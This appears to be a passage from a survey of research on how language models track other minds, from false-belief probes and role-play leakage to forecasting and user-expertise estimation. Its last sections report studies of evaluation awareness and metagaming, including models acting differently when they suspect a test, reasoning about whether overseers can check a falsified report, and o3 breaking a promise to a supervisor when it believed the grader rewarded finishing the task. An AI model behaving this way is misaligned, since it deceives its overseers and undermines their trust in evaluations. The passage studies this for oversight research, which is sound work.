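In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". This is true in both versions, but Noor believes it only if she saw the swap. They recorded the model's activations at the end of the text and trained probes to predict, from those numbers alone, whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. Each probe has the form

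ŷ = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of activations from one of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from w, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability with the function σ. Training chooses the weights and the constant.

Many attention heads contained enough information to tell whether the statement was true. Most heads did not contain enough to predict what Noor believed better than chance, but probes on a group in the middle of the network predicted it with over 80% accuracy on stories they had not been trained on. Mistral-7B therefore had some record of Noor's view. But when asked directly what characters like Noor believed, it was right in 95% of the stories where the character had seen the change and only 33% of those where the character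 had missed it.

To test whether the model uses this record, Zhu and colleagues changed its activations while it was answering. The weights of a probe define a direction, and adding a multiple of that direction to the activations should make the model behave more as if the probe's answer were yes. Adding the direction for "Noor believes this" did almost nothing, even though the probe could read her belief well. Adding the direction for "Noor believes this and it is false" raised accuracy on false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%. The share of scenarios in which the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. Random changes of the same kind had no such effect.

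The same method worked less well on DeepSeek-7B. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 73% to 63%, and the share of scenarios with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The method probably mostly made the model more likely to label characters as mistaken, rather than better at telling which ones were.

A successful probe does not show that a model tracks beliefs in general. In the barista stories, a probe can succeed if the model only combines two facts, whether the text says that Noor saw the swap and whether the statement names the first milk or the second. This combination would give the wrong answer if the coworker told her about the swap afterwards. However, Zhu and colleagues found that the useful directions depend mostly on the relevant parts of the story, such as the swap and whether Noor saw it. They also found that a direction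 learned from questions about beliefs helped somewhat with predicting actions. In Mistral-7B, it raised accuracy from 30% to 40% on stories in which the character had missed the change.

A model's representation of what a character believes can also change with the wording of the prompt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, these representations shift even with prompt changes that should make no difference, while representations of what is true in the story stay fairly stable. A probe that reads Noor's belief correctly under one set of instructions may therefore fail under another.

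Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, trace how a model gets from the story to its answer. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other does. A question about what Carla believes the cup contains should get the answer "coffee". They found that Llama-3-70B works this out in stages:

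1. The model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance, so that Carla is the second character, the cup the second object and coffee the second drink.
2. Where the word "coffee" appears, it stores the labels of Carla and the cup alongside the label of the drink.
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the labels of Carla and the cup to the end of the text and uses them to find the place in the story where the same labels are stored. From there it retrieves the label "second drink".
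4. It uses that label to find the word itself, "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model places one copy of a marker with the stored information and another where the information will be needed. It then retrieves the information by matching the two copies.

The evidence comes from copying the model's activations from a second story into the original one. In the original story, the first drink is Bob's beer, and the model answers the question with "coffee". In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. If the model had already retrieved the word for the drink when its activations were copied, its answer should change to "tea". If it had retrieved only the label "first drink", the answer should change to "beer". Copying from layers 34 to 52, which are among the successive steps the model uses to process text, produced "beer", which is wrong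 for both stories. Copying after layer 56 produced "tea". This pattern would be hard to explain if the model were simply associating Carla with a likely drink.

If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the model uses another lookback to retrieve information about what Bob did. By changing the model's activations for the sentence about who can see whom, Prakash and colleagues could make it answer a question about the other character's drink to which it had previously answered "unknown". They have not determined exactly what information this step retrieves, because stories with only two characters allow more than one possibility.

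The lookback experiments used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results explain its successes and not its mistakes. Each story also included an explicit statement of who can see whom. The model gets no such statement that Mary cannot see into a can or that Mark cannot see into the brush, so it has to infer this before it has anything to look up. The experiments don't show how, or how often, it makes that inference.

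## Judging someone who knows less than the model

A model that sends Mark to help the injured person may have overlooked that he cannot see into the trees. But people can misjudge others even when they are aware of what those others don't know. A teacher who has just solved a puzzle knows that her pupils haven't seen the solution, but she may still expect them to find it faster than they will. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging someone who knows less.

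In 2007, Susan Birch and Paul Bloom measured the effect in adults with a variant of Sally's story. A girl puts her violin in the blue one of four containers and goes out. Her sister moves the violin to a different container and then rearranges the containers. Some participants learned only that the violin was now in a different container. Others learned that it was in the red one, which now stood where the blue one had been. All of them estimated how likely the girl was to look first in each container. The girl doesn't know about the move, so knowing where the violin went shouldn't affect a participant's estimates. But participants who knew it was in the red container gave that container a probability 11 percentage points higher than those who didn't.

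Language models might share this human bias. They have read far more than any user, they cannot hide part of their input from themselves while they answer, and their training rewards them for using whatever in the input helps to answer a question. However, one direct test suggests that a fairly recent model does not have the bias.

Nutchanon Yongsatianchot, whose paper in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) reports the human figures above, gave the violin task to three OpenAI models. GPT-5 put almost 100% on the blue container whether or not the prompt revealed where the violin was. GPT-4o mini put only 12% to 35% on it and spread the rest over the other containers, as if the question were where the violin might be. It did this even when the prompt didn't reveal the location, so its error was a failure to take the girl's point of view rather than the curse of knowledge. GPT-4o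 did better when the prompt revealed the location (77% on blue) than when it didn't (43%), the reverse of the human pattern.

GPT-5's perfect score comes from a single task of a very familiar kind. When Yongsatianchot asked it to predict how people would answer, it mentioned published research on such tasks in about half of its chains of thought. GPT-5 did not show the bias itself, but it underestimated how much the bias affects people. It predicted that they would put 80% to 85% on the blue container, when they had put 59% to 71% on it.

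### Speaking for a character who knows less

In the violin task, the model judges someone. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether a model speaking as someone can hold back what that person doesn't know. Some games and simulations use language models to voice their characters. The software gives the model a record of who is present, who can hear whom, and which languages each character understands, so the model has more information than the character it plays.

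In one scene, the model plays Mira Sen. Her colleague Alex says the glove is in the church, but the record marks his words as inaudible to Mira. A companion then asks her what she has found out about the item and its location. She should say she has found out nothing. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, had her reply, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church".

One such reply could in principle be a lucky guess, so every scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. Zhang scores each reply by whether it names the object or place from its own scene, called the target, and whether it names the object or place from the twin, called the foil:

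net use = share of replies that name the target − share that name the foil

Three ways of playing Mira show what the subtraction does.

| Mira's replies | Glove in the church | Broom in the stairwell | Net use |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reports the hidden fact in both scenes | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 100 points |
| She guesses "the church" in both scenes | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 points |
| She says she heard nothing in both scenes | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 points |

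Qwen3.5-9B behaved as in the first row. In the twin scene, it had Mira report the broom in the stairwell. But when Zhang showed it the same record in a separate prompt and asked whether Mira had heard the remark, it answered "No" both times.

Most of the open-weight models did the same. In the first of Zhang's studies, 11 of them played characters from a computer game in 288 scenes. Net use was 66.7 percentage points for speech in a language not on the character's list, and 72.2 points for English speech marked as inaudible. No model was below 45 points on either. When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless noise, only 0.3% of replies named the target, so the leaks came from the words.

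Misreading the record explains little of this. Ten of the 11 models each correctly said in at least 87% of scenes that the character could not understand the foreign speech. Counting only the scenes where a model got this right, net use was 68.4 points, slightly higher than before. Misreading mattered more for inaudible speech, which Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano often said the character had heard. In some replies the character contradicted itself, as when one claimed not to understand a word and then added, "Something about the parking lot, though."

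A correct answer about what Mira heard is modest evidence of second-order knowledge, because the model could read in the record that the remark was inaudible to her. It does show that the model had the information it needed and could report it. In people, the curse of knowledge distorts the judgement itself, whereas most of these models judged correctly when asked and then failed to use that judgement when they spoke. This is closer to SimpleToM's gap between stating what Mary knows and predicting what she will do. GPT-5's success with the violin therefore does not conflict with Zhang's results, since the two tests measure different things.

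The companion's question accounts for part of the leak. Net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, a question that invites an answer with some content. It was still 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next.

Zhang suggests that models have learned the habit from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things the characters fail to notice. If so, a model continuing a scene in the author's role would put the author's knowledge into the dialogue. Models that wrote the character's line explicitly as the scene's author leaked almost as much as models that played the character (76 and 81 points, compared with 82 and 87). This fits the explanation, but a general tendency to use whatever is in the prompt would produce the same result.

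The problem extends beyond speech in the first study's scenes. In a second study with simpler records and newly invented characters, net use was 60.6 points for actions the character could not see and 72 points for private messages sent to someone else. Zhang also had four of the models choose which of two places a character would search. Moving the hidden object to a place raised the chance that the character searched there by 49 to 63 points, depending on how the information was hidden from the character.

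### Why a good score may not carry over

Closed commercial models did much better. Five of the six that Zhang tested had net use of 9 points or less in every core condition of the first study. These five models still reported the speech about 99% of the time when the character could hear and understand it, so their low net use did not come from omitting speech in general. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had net use of 26 points for foreign speech, which fell to 3 points when Zhang raised its reasoning effort.

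The last two columns of this table come from a further experiment. Zhang started with the second study's plainer prompts for inaudible speech, then replaced four features with those from the first study's prompts: the general instructions, the description of the character, the layout of the record and the wording of the question.

| Net use, in points | Foreign speech, first study | Inaudible speech, first study | Inaudible speech, plain prompt | Plain prompt with all four changes |
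|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

Someone who tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only with the plain prompt would have concluded that it never leaks. Two open-weight models were even more sensitive to the prompt. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the record changed, and Qwen3.8-27B went from 9 to 68 points when only the character's description changed. Neither change affects what the character can hear. Both effects reappeared on 96 new scenes, so they are unlikely to be due to the choice of original scenes.

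Instructions only partly helped the open-weight models. Telling them that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, but also made them withhold some things the character did know. Letting them reason before answering made little difference for most of them. Asking them to list what the character could perceive, and then answer from that list, cut net use by 65% on average. This worked well for models that kept the hidden fact off the list, but GLM-4.7-Flash included it in 91% of scenes with foreign speech.

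The reliable remedy was to keep the hidden fact from the model. In the second study, Zhang replaced each event that the character could not perceive with whatever she could still observe, such as Alex appearing to put something away. Average net use fell from 60.7 points to zero, and characters still reported what they were entitled to know. But the software must first work out who can perceive what, so it supplies the second-order knowledge that the model would otherwise need. A person who asks an assistant to draft an email to a colleague has no record of the colleague's knowledge to give it.

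### Forecasting without hindsight

It is impossible to remove information that the model learned in training. Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether a company could have foreseen in 2022 that a shortage would begin the next year. The model knows about the shortage and has to reason as if it did not.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested something close to this. Some researchers measure how well models predict events by asking about past events, whose outcomes are already known, and telling the models to ignore everything they learned after a certain date. Li and colleagues gave nine models more than 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and told them to use only information from before 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions were settled before any model's training data ended, so the models could have read the answers. The rest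 were settled after every model's training data ended.

They scored each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p that the model gave and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

B = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Without the instruction, models did far better on the questions whose answers they could have read than on the others. The instruction removed only 48% of that advantage.

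Human forecasters on Metaculus found the two sets of questions about equally hard, with early forecasts scoring 0.232 on the first set and 0.243 on the second, which suggests that the earlier questions were not simply easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, which were settled in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ran to about the end of that year, while GPT-5.1's stopped in September. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. Better forecasting skill probably doesn't explain this difference, because GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have read about, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek-V3.2's 0.23. The size of the difference may not be typical, since only one pair of models was compared.

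Sometimes the leak was obvious. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100%, citing the application's ratification by Turkey's and Hungary's parliaments. Usually, though, the chain of thought showed no sign of a leak. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the chains of thought for references to later events, and it found none in more than 98% of them. Human annotators agreed with 94% of its verdicts on a sample of 36. Yet the forecasts were still better than they should have been without later knowledge. A chain of thought that keeps to the permitted dates is therefore weak evidence that later knowledge did not affect the forecast.

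Models trained to reason at length had the cleanest chains of thought and kept a larger advantage than the others. Li and colleagues think that training has taught these models to construct respectable arguments for answers they already remember. These models may also just remember more. The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics, perhaps because elections and wars get much more coverage.

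The study tested forecasts, not judgments about what a well-informed person would have thought in December 2022. A model might do better at those judgments, because it can recall what people wrote at the time instead of having to ignore what happened next. The lawyer would do well to ask for such a judgment, though the study didn't test whether this helps.

### Playing a ten-year-old

Publishers and researchers would like to try out test questions on simulated pupils, which are cheaper than real ones. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones, using nearly 72,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils, mostly aged 8 to 11, to questions about short texts. They asked six models to read the same texts and answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 would. The prompt warned that the pupil might not always be right.

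The real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while the models simulating them answered between 95.6% and 98.5% correctly. Stronger models from the same company simulated the pupils less accurately because they made even fewer mistakes. By one measure of how the scores were spread, random answers matched the pupils' results more closely than any model's answers did.

The scores alone don't rule out that the models know what children find hard. If 70% of pupils get a question right, the most likely answer from a typical pupil is the right one. A model could know exactly how hard every question is, give the most likely answer each time, and still score far above the class average. Asking the model what share of pupils would get each question right would test this knowledge more directly.

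Balog and Bakken's remedy resembles Zhang's, in that they limit what the model can see. It has two steps:

1. The model reads the text and writes down a few facts from it. In one version it notes up to four facts before seeing the question. In the other it sees the question first and notes up to two.
2. The program removes the text, and the model answers from its notes.

These limits came from psychological research on how much people can hold in mind and were not tuned to the pupils' scores. With four facts and without seeing the question, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 3.1 percentage points of the pupils' average, compared with 28.5 points when it was only told to act like a pupil. For GPT-5.4, the difference shrank from 28.7 points to 12.9.

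Balog and Bakken compared how difficult each question was for real pupils and for pupils simulated by language models. Between two halves of the real pupils, the correlation in difficulty was about 0.9. The version of the simulation that best matched the real pupils' average score had a correlation with them of only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the model, and the version that saw the question first reached 0.46 at best. Random guessing scored 0.41, probably because questions with several boxes to tick are hard for guessers and children alike. From these simulations, a test designer could learn roughly how well a class will do, but not much about which questions will cause trouble.

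Keeping a random selection of facts worked about as well as letting the model choose the important ones. So the improvement comes from having less information, and little of it from any understanding of what a child would remember. Balog and Bakken also limit their claim, noting that a real ten-year-old may miss the point of a text or remember it wrongly, while the model's notes are accurate.

### Estimating what users know

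An assistant answering a question about quantum computing has to decide how much to explain. Unless it recognises the user from its training data, as it may a published researcher, it has little evidence of what she knows except what she writes. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, gave GPT-4o exam questions as if users had asked them, and had it place each user on a five-level scale from novice to expert or answer "unknown". They repeated every question five times.

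On a set of difficult questions from many subjects, GPT-4o answered "unknown" 28% of the time, and its agreement with itself was 41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. On school science questions, it answered "unknown" 83% of the time, with agreement of 31. Cao and Huang count both the "unknown" answers and the inconsistency as failures. But as they point out, anyone can copy a question full of technical terms from a website, so "unknown" is often the best answer. The inconsistency is the real fault, because if the model labels someone an expert on one run and a novice on the next from the same question, neither label is good evidence of what she knows.

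PASSING asks the user an average of 1.2 questions before judging her expertise, which reportedly nearly triples the accuracy of its estimates. However, the questions were developed on simulated users, with GPT-4o mini playing the novices. Its instructions left out some of the relevant concepts, but these were presumably still available from its training. Balog and Bakken's results give some reason to doubt that it would answer as a real novice would.

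A long history of messages contains more evidence of what someone knows than a single question does. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) used about 27,000 messages that 43 people had sent on a company's Slack, a workplace chat service, over seven and a half years. Seven models picked out technical terms from the messages and judged how well each person knew them. Then 27 of the 43 people rated their own knowledge of the terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates.

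The models' estimates differed from these ratings by an average of 21.1 points for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 33.4 for the worst, GPT-4o. If the ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, someone who knew nothing about the employees could answer 50 every time and be wrong by 25 points on average. Only the two Gemini models did better than that. The real ratings may have been spread differently, and Watanabe and Ishimaru give no such baseline, so it is unclear how much the messages improved the models' estimates. The models also had only three levels to choose from, which would have reduced their accuracy somewhat even if they had judged everyone well.

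The number of messages each participant had sent ranged from 3 to more than 10,000. Estimates were often poor for those who had sent very few, but beyond that the error did not fall steadily as the number of messages rose. Much office chat is people thanking each other and arranging meetings, and people may know a lot that they never mention at work.

The larger problem is that nobody measured what the participants knew. Watanabe and Ishimaru treated each person's self-rating as the truth, so an error of 30 points could mean that the model misjudged her or that she misjudged herself. Two people with the same knowledge may also rate themselves differently, because one compares herself with beginners and the other with the best engineer in the office.

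*RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2026) compared people's ratings of their own product knowledge with their scores on a test. Participants rated themselves as novices, intermediates or experts on a type of product, such as bicycles or laptops, and then judged 30 factual statements about it. The ratings and test scores were only weakly related. Each participant then talked to a shopping assistant and tried to identify a particular product from a description of what the buyer needed. Self-described novices succeeded more often than self-described experts (44.4% to 36.4%), but when participants were grouped by test score, experts succeeded more often than novices (40.4% to 35.9%).

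They attribute the first result to overconfidence among people who know little, but the groups are too small to make that convincing. The top and bottom fifths of the test contained only about 100 people each, so a difference of 4.5 points could easily be chance. The 8-point difference between self-described novices and experts could also be chance. The assistant's explanations also steered people towards the product, so finding it didn't depend on expertise alone. The weak relationship between ratings and test scores is the better reason to distrust the ratings.

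The test scores did correspond to small differences in how people wrote. Participants in the top fifth averaged 17.3 words per message, compared with 14 for those in the bottom fifth, and low scorers used more general words such as "good" and "comfort". A model could use these clues, but a short message from a hurried expert would easily mislead it. Even a test covers only the facts its writers thought to include, but it would still have been a better standard for the Slack study than self-ratings. A few questions on each term could have shown whether an employee who rated herself at 80 knew more than a colleague who chose 50.

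## What models believe about their evaluators

Evaluators could write down before a test who they are, what they can see and how they will mark the answers, and researchers could then check a model's beliefs against that record. Nobody has a similarly full record of what an employee knows. So far, though, researchers have mostly scored models on whether they can tell that they are being evaluated.

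A model that receives a maths problem about the price of apples might believe that the problem is a test, that a particular company set it, that the testers will read its working, and that they will give marks only for the final number. Any of these beliefs can be wrong while the others are right.

| The model's belief | What would settle it | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| This is a test | Where the prompt came from | Scored the belief against the record |
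| Who is running it | The evaluators' identity | Noted errors in passing |
| What the evaluator can observe | The logs and files the evaluator had | Counted how often models reason about it |
| What the evaluator rewards | The scoring program or marking instructions | Counted how often models reason about it, or changed the belief and observed what the model did |

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to ask. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as coding sessions and chats that people had shared. They showed each transcript to a model and put up to five questions to it, for instance whether the exchange came from a benchmark or from a live product. An answer v counts as 1 if it means "test" and 0 if it means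 "real use", and the transcript's score is the average over the K questions:

P(eval) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) ÷ K

If three of a model's five answers point to a test, the transcript scores 0.6. The researchers then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. A model that separates the two groups perfectly gets 1, and a model that calls everything a test gets 0.5. The question itself may make a model suspicious, but if it raises all the scores about equally, their order stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

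Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and each company's newest model outscored its older ones. Needham and colleagues had used a similar method on different transcripts in 2025, where the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

AUROC measures how well a model ranks transcripts, not the share it classifies correctly, so a model with an AUROC of 0.89 can still call far too many of them tests. This seems to happen. In a side experiment, six models each answered two questions about genuine coding sessions, and about half of their answers were "test".

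The scores the models gave also depended on which model had produced the session, which should not have mattered because all the sessions were equally real. Every model gave its lowest scores to sessions in which Claude Opus 4.5 had done the work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues calculate that this factor accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores.

The wording of the question also made a large difference. On two benchmarks built from realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the exchange, but usually did when asked about its origin. Only "test" counts as correct, but a model could reasonably think that somebody once needed the task done and that it is now part of a benchmark, so the questions may have caused some of these errors.

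One question in the set tests second-order knowledge directly, by asking whether the person making the request already seems to know what a good response would look like. Examiners usually know this, while people with a broken program usually don't. But the researchers have no record of what each person knew, so they score the answer by where the transcript came from. If a teacher asked a model to solve a problem she had already solved, a model that correctly recognized that she knew the answer would be marked wrong.

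Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that models answer honestly when asked, which the researchers did not test.

### Mentioning it unprompted

Researchers can also search a model's chain of thought for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Companies publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and outside evaluators publish others. The rate of such remarks depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that, on one set of artificial scenarios that closely resembled scenarios used in training, the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. In Anthropic's broader audits of the model's behaviour, the rate was 10% to 15%.

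Apollo Research tests models for deception. According to its *A Science of Scheming*, Meta's Muse Spark (May 2026) had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed, though the summary gives no percentage. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) covers deception, scheming and sabotage but not evaluation awareness. In February, Apollo had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model said so often that it was in a test that Apollo did not think the results would be reliable.

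Some models rarely mention that they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and collected three answers to each. They used another model, GPT-5.4, to check the answers for signs of evaluation awareness. It found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

A model may notice that it is being tested and not mention it because it has no reason to. The best evidence for this comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026), a study published by OpenAI. It follows the company's o3 model through reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. The study used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model said it was in an alignment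 test in 2% of its attempts at the start of this training and in 20.6% by the end. It never said this during tests of ability, where it would have been wrong.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that the rise came from o3 becoming more inclined to bring up whether it was being tested, rather than better at recognizing tests. When researchers showed the model transcripts and asked which were tests, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period.

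Another of their experiments supports this. They told the model it was being evaluated. In one version, a high score would stop the company from releasing the model, and in the other a low score would. Over training, the model came to mention the evaluation more often only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose. It had been told about the evaluation in both, so how often a model mentions a test partly reflects how much the test matters to its decision.

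### Looking for it in the activations

Probes might reveal recognition that a model doesn't mention. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the activations for the two gives a direction, v. For any new prompt with activations a, the probe's score is

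s = a·v

with higher scores for prompts that look more like real use. They tried this on real chat messages and on prompts from the honesty test. At its best layer, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models.

The probe's scores barely correlated with what the models said. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in size, and in most of the models a random direction did about as well. This is weaker evidence that the two are separate than it looks, because the models rarely mentioned testing, which left the probe little to predict. When the researchers pushed activations towards the "evaluator" side of the probe's direction, three of the four models they tried this on mentioned evaluation more, so the direction does have some connection with the remarks.

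A bigger problem is that test prompts usually look different from ordinary messages. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports an experiment that varied a prompt's layout separately from whether it was a test. Probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks, and failed to separate tests from real use when both were written as free text. A model that relied on layout would often be right, since most prompts laid out like exam questions probably come from tests, but it would also mistake a student who pasted in homework questions for an evaluator.

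A model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, optional notes about what kind of data a program expects, more often in contexts that looked like tests. They then removed every detected remark about testing from the models' reasoning. One model still used type hints 7% more often in test-like contexts, and another 65.3% more often. Because the researchers trained this habit into the models, the results don't show how often ordinary models respond this way.

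Anthropic has used its models' activations to estimate how often they are aware of being evaluated or graded. In its audits of Claude Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of evaluation awareness, and in most of these the model did not mention it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. The model was right in those episodes, because reinforcement learning does score its answers.

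### Who is testing, and what they can see

In a tabletop role-playing game, a player is metagaming if her character avoids a door because the player has read in the rulebook that there is a trap behind it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. They stress that the reasoning need not be correct. For example, a model may realise that it is in an alignment test but conclude that the testers want it to follow every instruction, when they want to see it refuse a dangerous one.

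Models' beliefs about who is testing them are hard even to identify. METR, which tests AI systems, reported that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was being tested but attributed the test to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya doubt that this is always a mistake. In five alignment tests, the o3 model they studied wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and seemed to use it for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. Other words changed meaning during training, with "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referring to supposed oversight from outside the task.

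An evaluator's name in a chain of thought may not reflect what the model believes, and even a correct name is not strong evidence of knowledge. When Apollo tested Muse Spark, the model reportedly named both Apollo and METR, and a model that lists well-known evaluators will often include the right one. In a better test, several organisations would run similar tasks and ask the model which of them was running each one, so that researchers could compare its accuracy with chance.

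Models do reason about what an evaluator can observe, which is the same kind of question as whether Noor saw her coworker swap the milk. In one test, o3 was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered whether anyone would know if it did, and correctly concluded that they would, because running code leaves a visible record.

In a less clear case, the model first answers a survey in private and then has to give a copy of its answers to a fictional "AI Safety Review Board". In its chain of thought, it supposed that "they can't check" whether the copy was accurate, then worried that a hidden evaluation might compare the two. The first thought may be right if "they" means the board, but it is wrong if "they" means the researchers, who could read both sets of answers and the chain of thought. A model in such a test has two audiences with different knowledge, and its pronouns may not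 show which one it means. Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often the model reasoned about oversight, which became more common during training, but not how often that reasoning was right.

Metagaming also appeared in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's coding tool inside the company, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. The model did not show in any of these cases that it knew it was in real use. But companies monitor some real use too, so a model that mistakes a customer for a tester could still be right that someone might read its output.

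### A disputed transcript

The definition of metagaming assumes that one can tell where a task ends, which a critic of the study argues is often impossible. The critic cites a transcript that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published themselves, in which a model reads a short text and has to say whether it is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model speculates at length about which dataset the question comes from and what the authors meant, then answers incorrectly.

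According to the critic, any careful reader would do this with such a vague question. Anyone can give a model a benchmark question, so it is unclear whether doing so counts as oversight by developers. The critic also points out that a prompt doesn't come with rules. One author may want the model to think about how she will mark its work, while another may find the same thoughts a distraction. The model can't tell which kind of author it has without thinking about the author, and that may already count as metagaming.

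In reply, one of the study's authors agreed that the concept needs a better definition and said the transcript was included to show how tangled this reasoning can become. Other transcripts are clearer. In one, the model is working on an impossible programming task and considers hidden tests that might run after it submits its work, though the task doesn't mention any. The study also says that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

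The critic is right that the boundary between metagaming and doing the task is unclear, and any count of metagaming depends on where researchers draw it. But vague prompts alone cannot explain why the counts rose, because the model faced the same tests early and late in training. The boundary also doesn't affect whether the model's beliefs are accurate. For example, a model's claim that hidden tests will run after it submits its work is true or false regardless of whether thinking about those tests counts as part of the task. Checking whether such claims are true would reveal more about what models know of their evaluators than counting them.

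### What the evaluator rewards

In reinforcement learning, the evaluator is usually a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the answers. A model could score well either because its goals match its developers' or because it has learned what the grader rewards. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

One could tell the model in the prompt that the grader wants something else and see what it does. But Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes take this for a trap. GPT-5.5 treated one such prompt as a test and followed the users' preference instead. They therefore changed what models believed by training them further, in three steps:

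1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, from an imaginary world. In one version of this world, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other version, the two preferences are the other way round.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each version. The documents describe only what each party prefers, so that the model cannot simply imitate the behaviour of other models.
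3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

Each version needs two parties with opposite preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party, and models assumed that others shared its preferences. A model that had learned that the grader liked a certain style of code might then use that style to please users.

If G is the grader, D the other party, f a behaviour and ¬f its opposite, the effect is the difference between two rates of f:

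gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing some programming work. The researchers tested two versions of o3, saved early and late in the same period of reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

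| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. By late in training, the model's honesty in these tasks therefore depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted.

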